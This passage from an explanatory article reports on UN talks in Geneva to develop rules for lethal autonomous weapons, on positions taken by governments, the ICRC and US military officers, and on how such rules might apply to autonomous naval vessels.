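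Some senior officers share the critics' caution. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but only once people were confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

### The UN talks

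International rules could set limits that no single navy could drop under pressure. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting such rules for lethal autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of discussion. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has two years to write a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

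The wording was a compromise. Most countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the governments settled on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible.

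The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). But in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. If those states wrote a treaty without the United States and Russia, it could be stricter, but it wouldn't bind two of the countries developing these weapons.

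The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Under such rules, an unmanned ship could still sail, search and report on its own, since none of that is an attack. Automatic missile defences would probably be restricted. A ship that hunted and attacked submarines on its own would be the hardest case, because a submarine is a military object with a crew inside, and governments would have to agree on how predictable the ship's software had to be. The experts' two years end in late 2028, about when the US Navy expects to receive the last of its 30 medium vessels.
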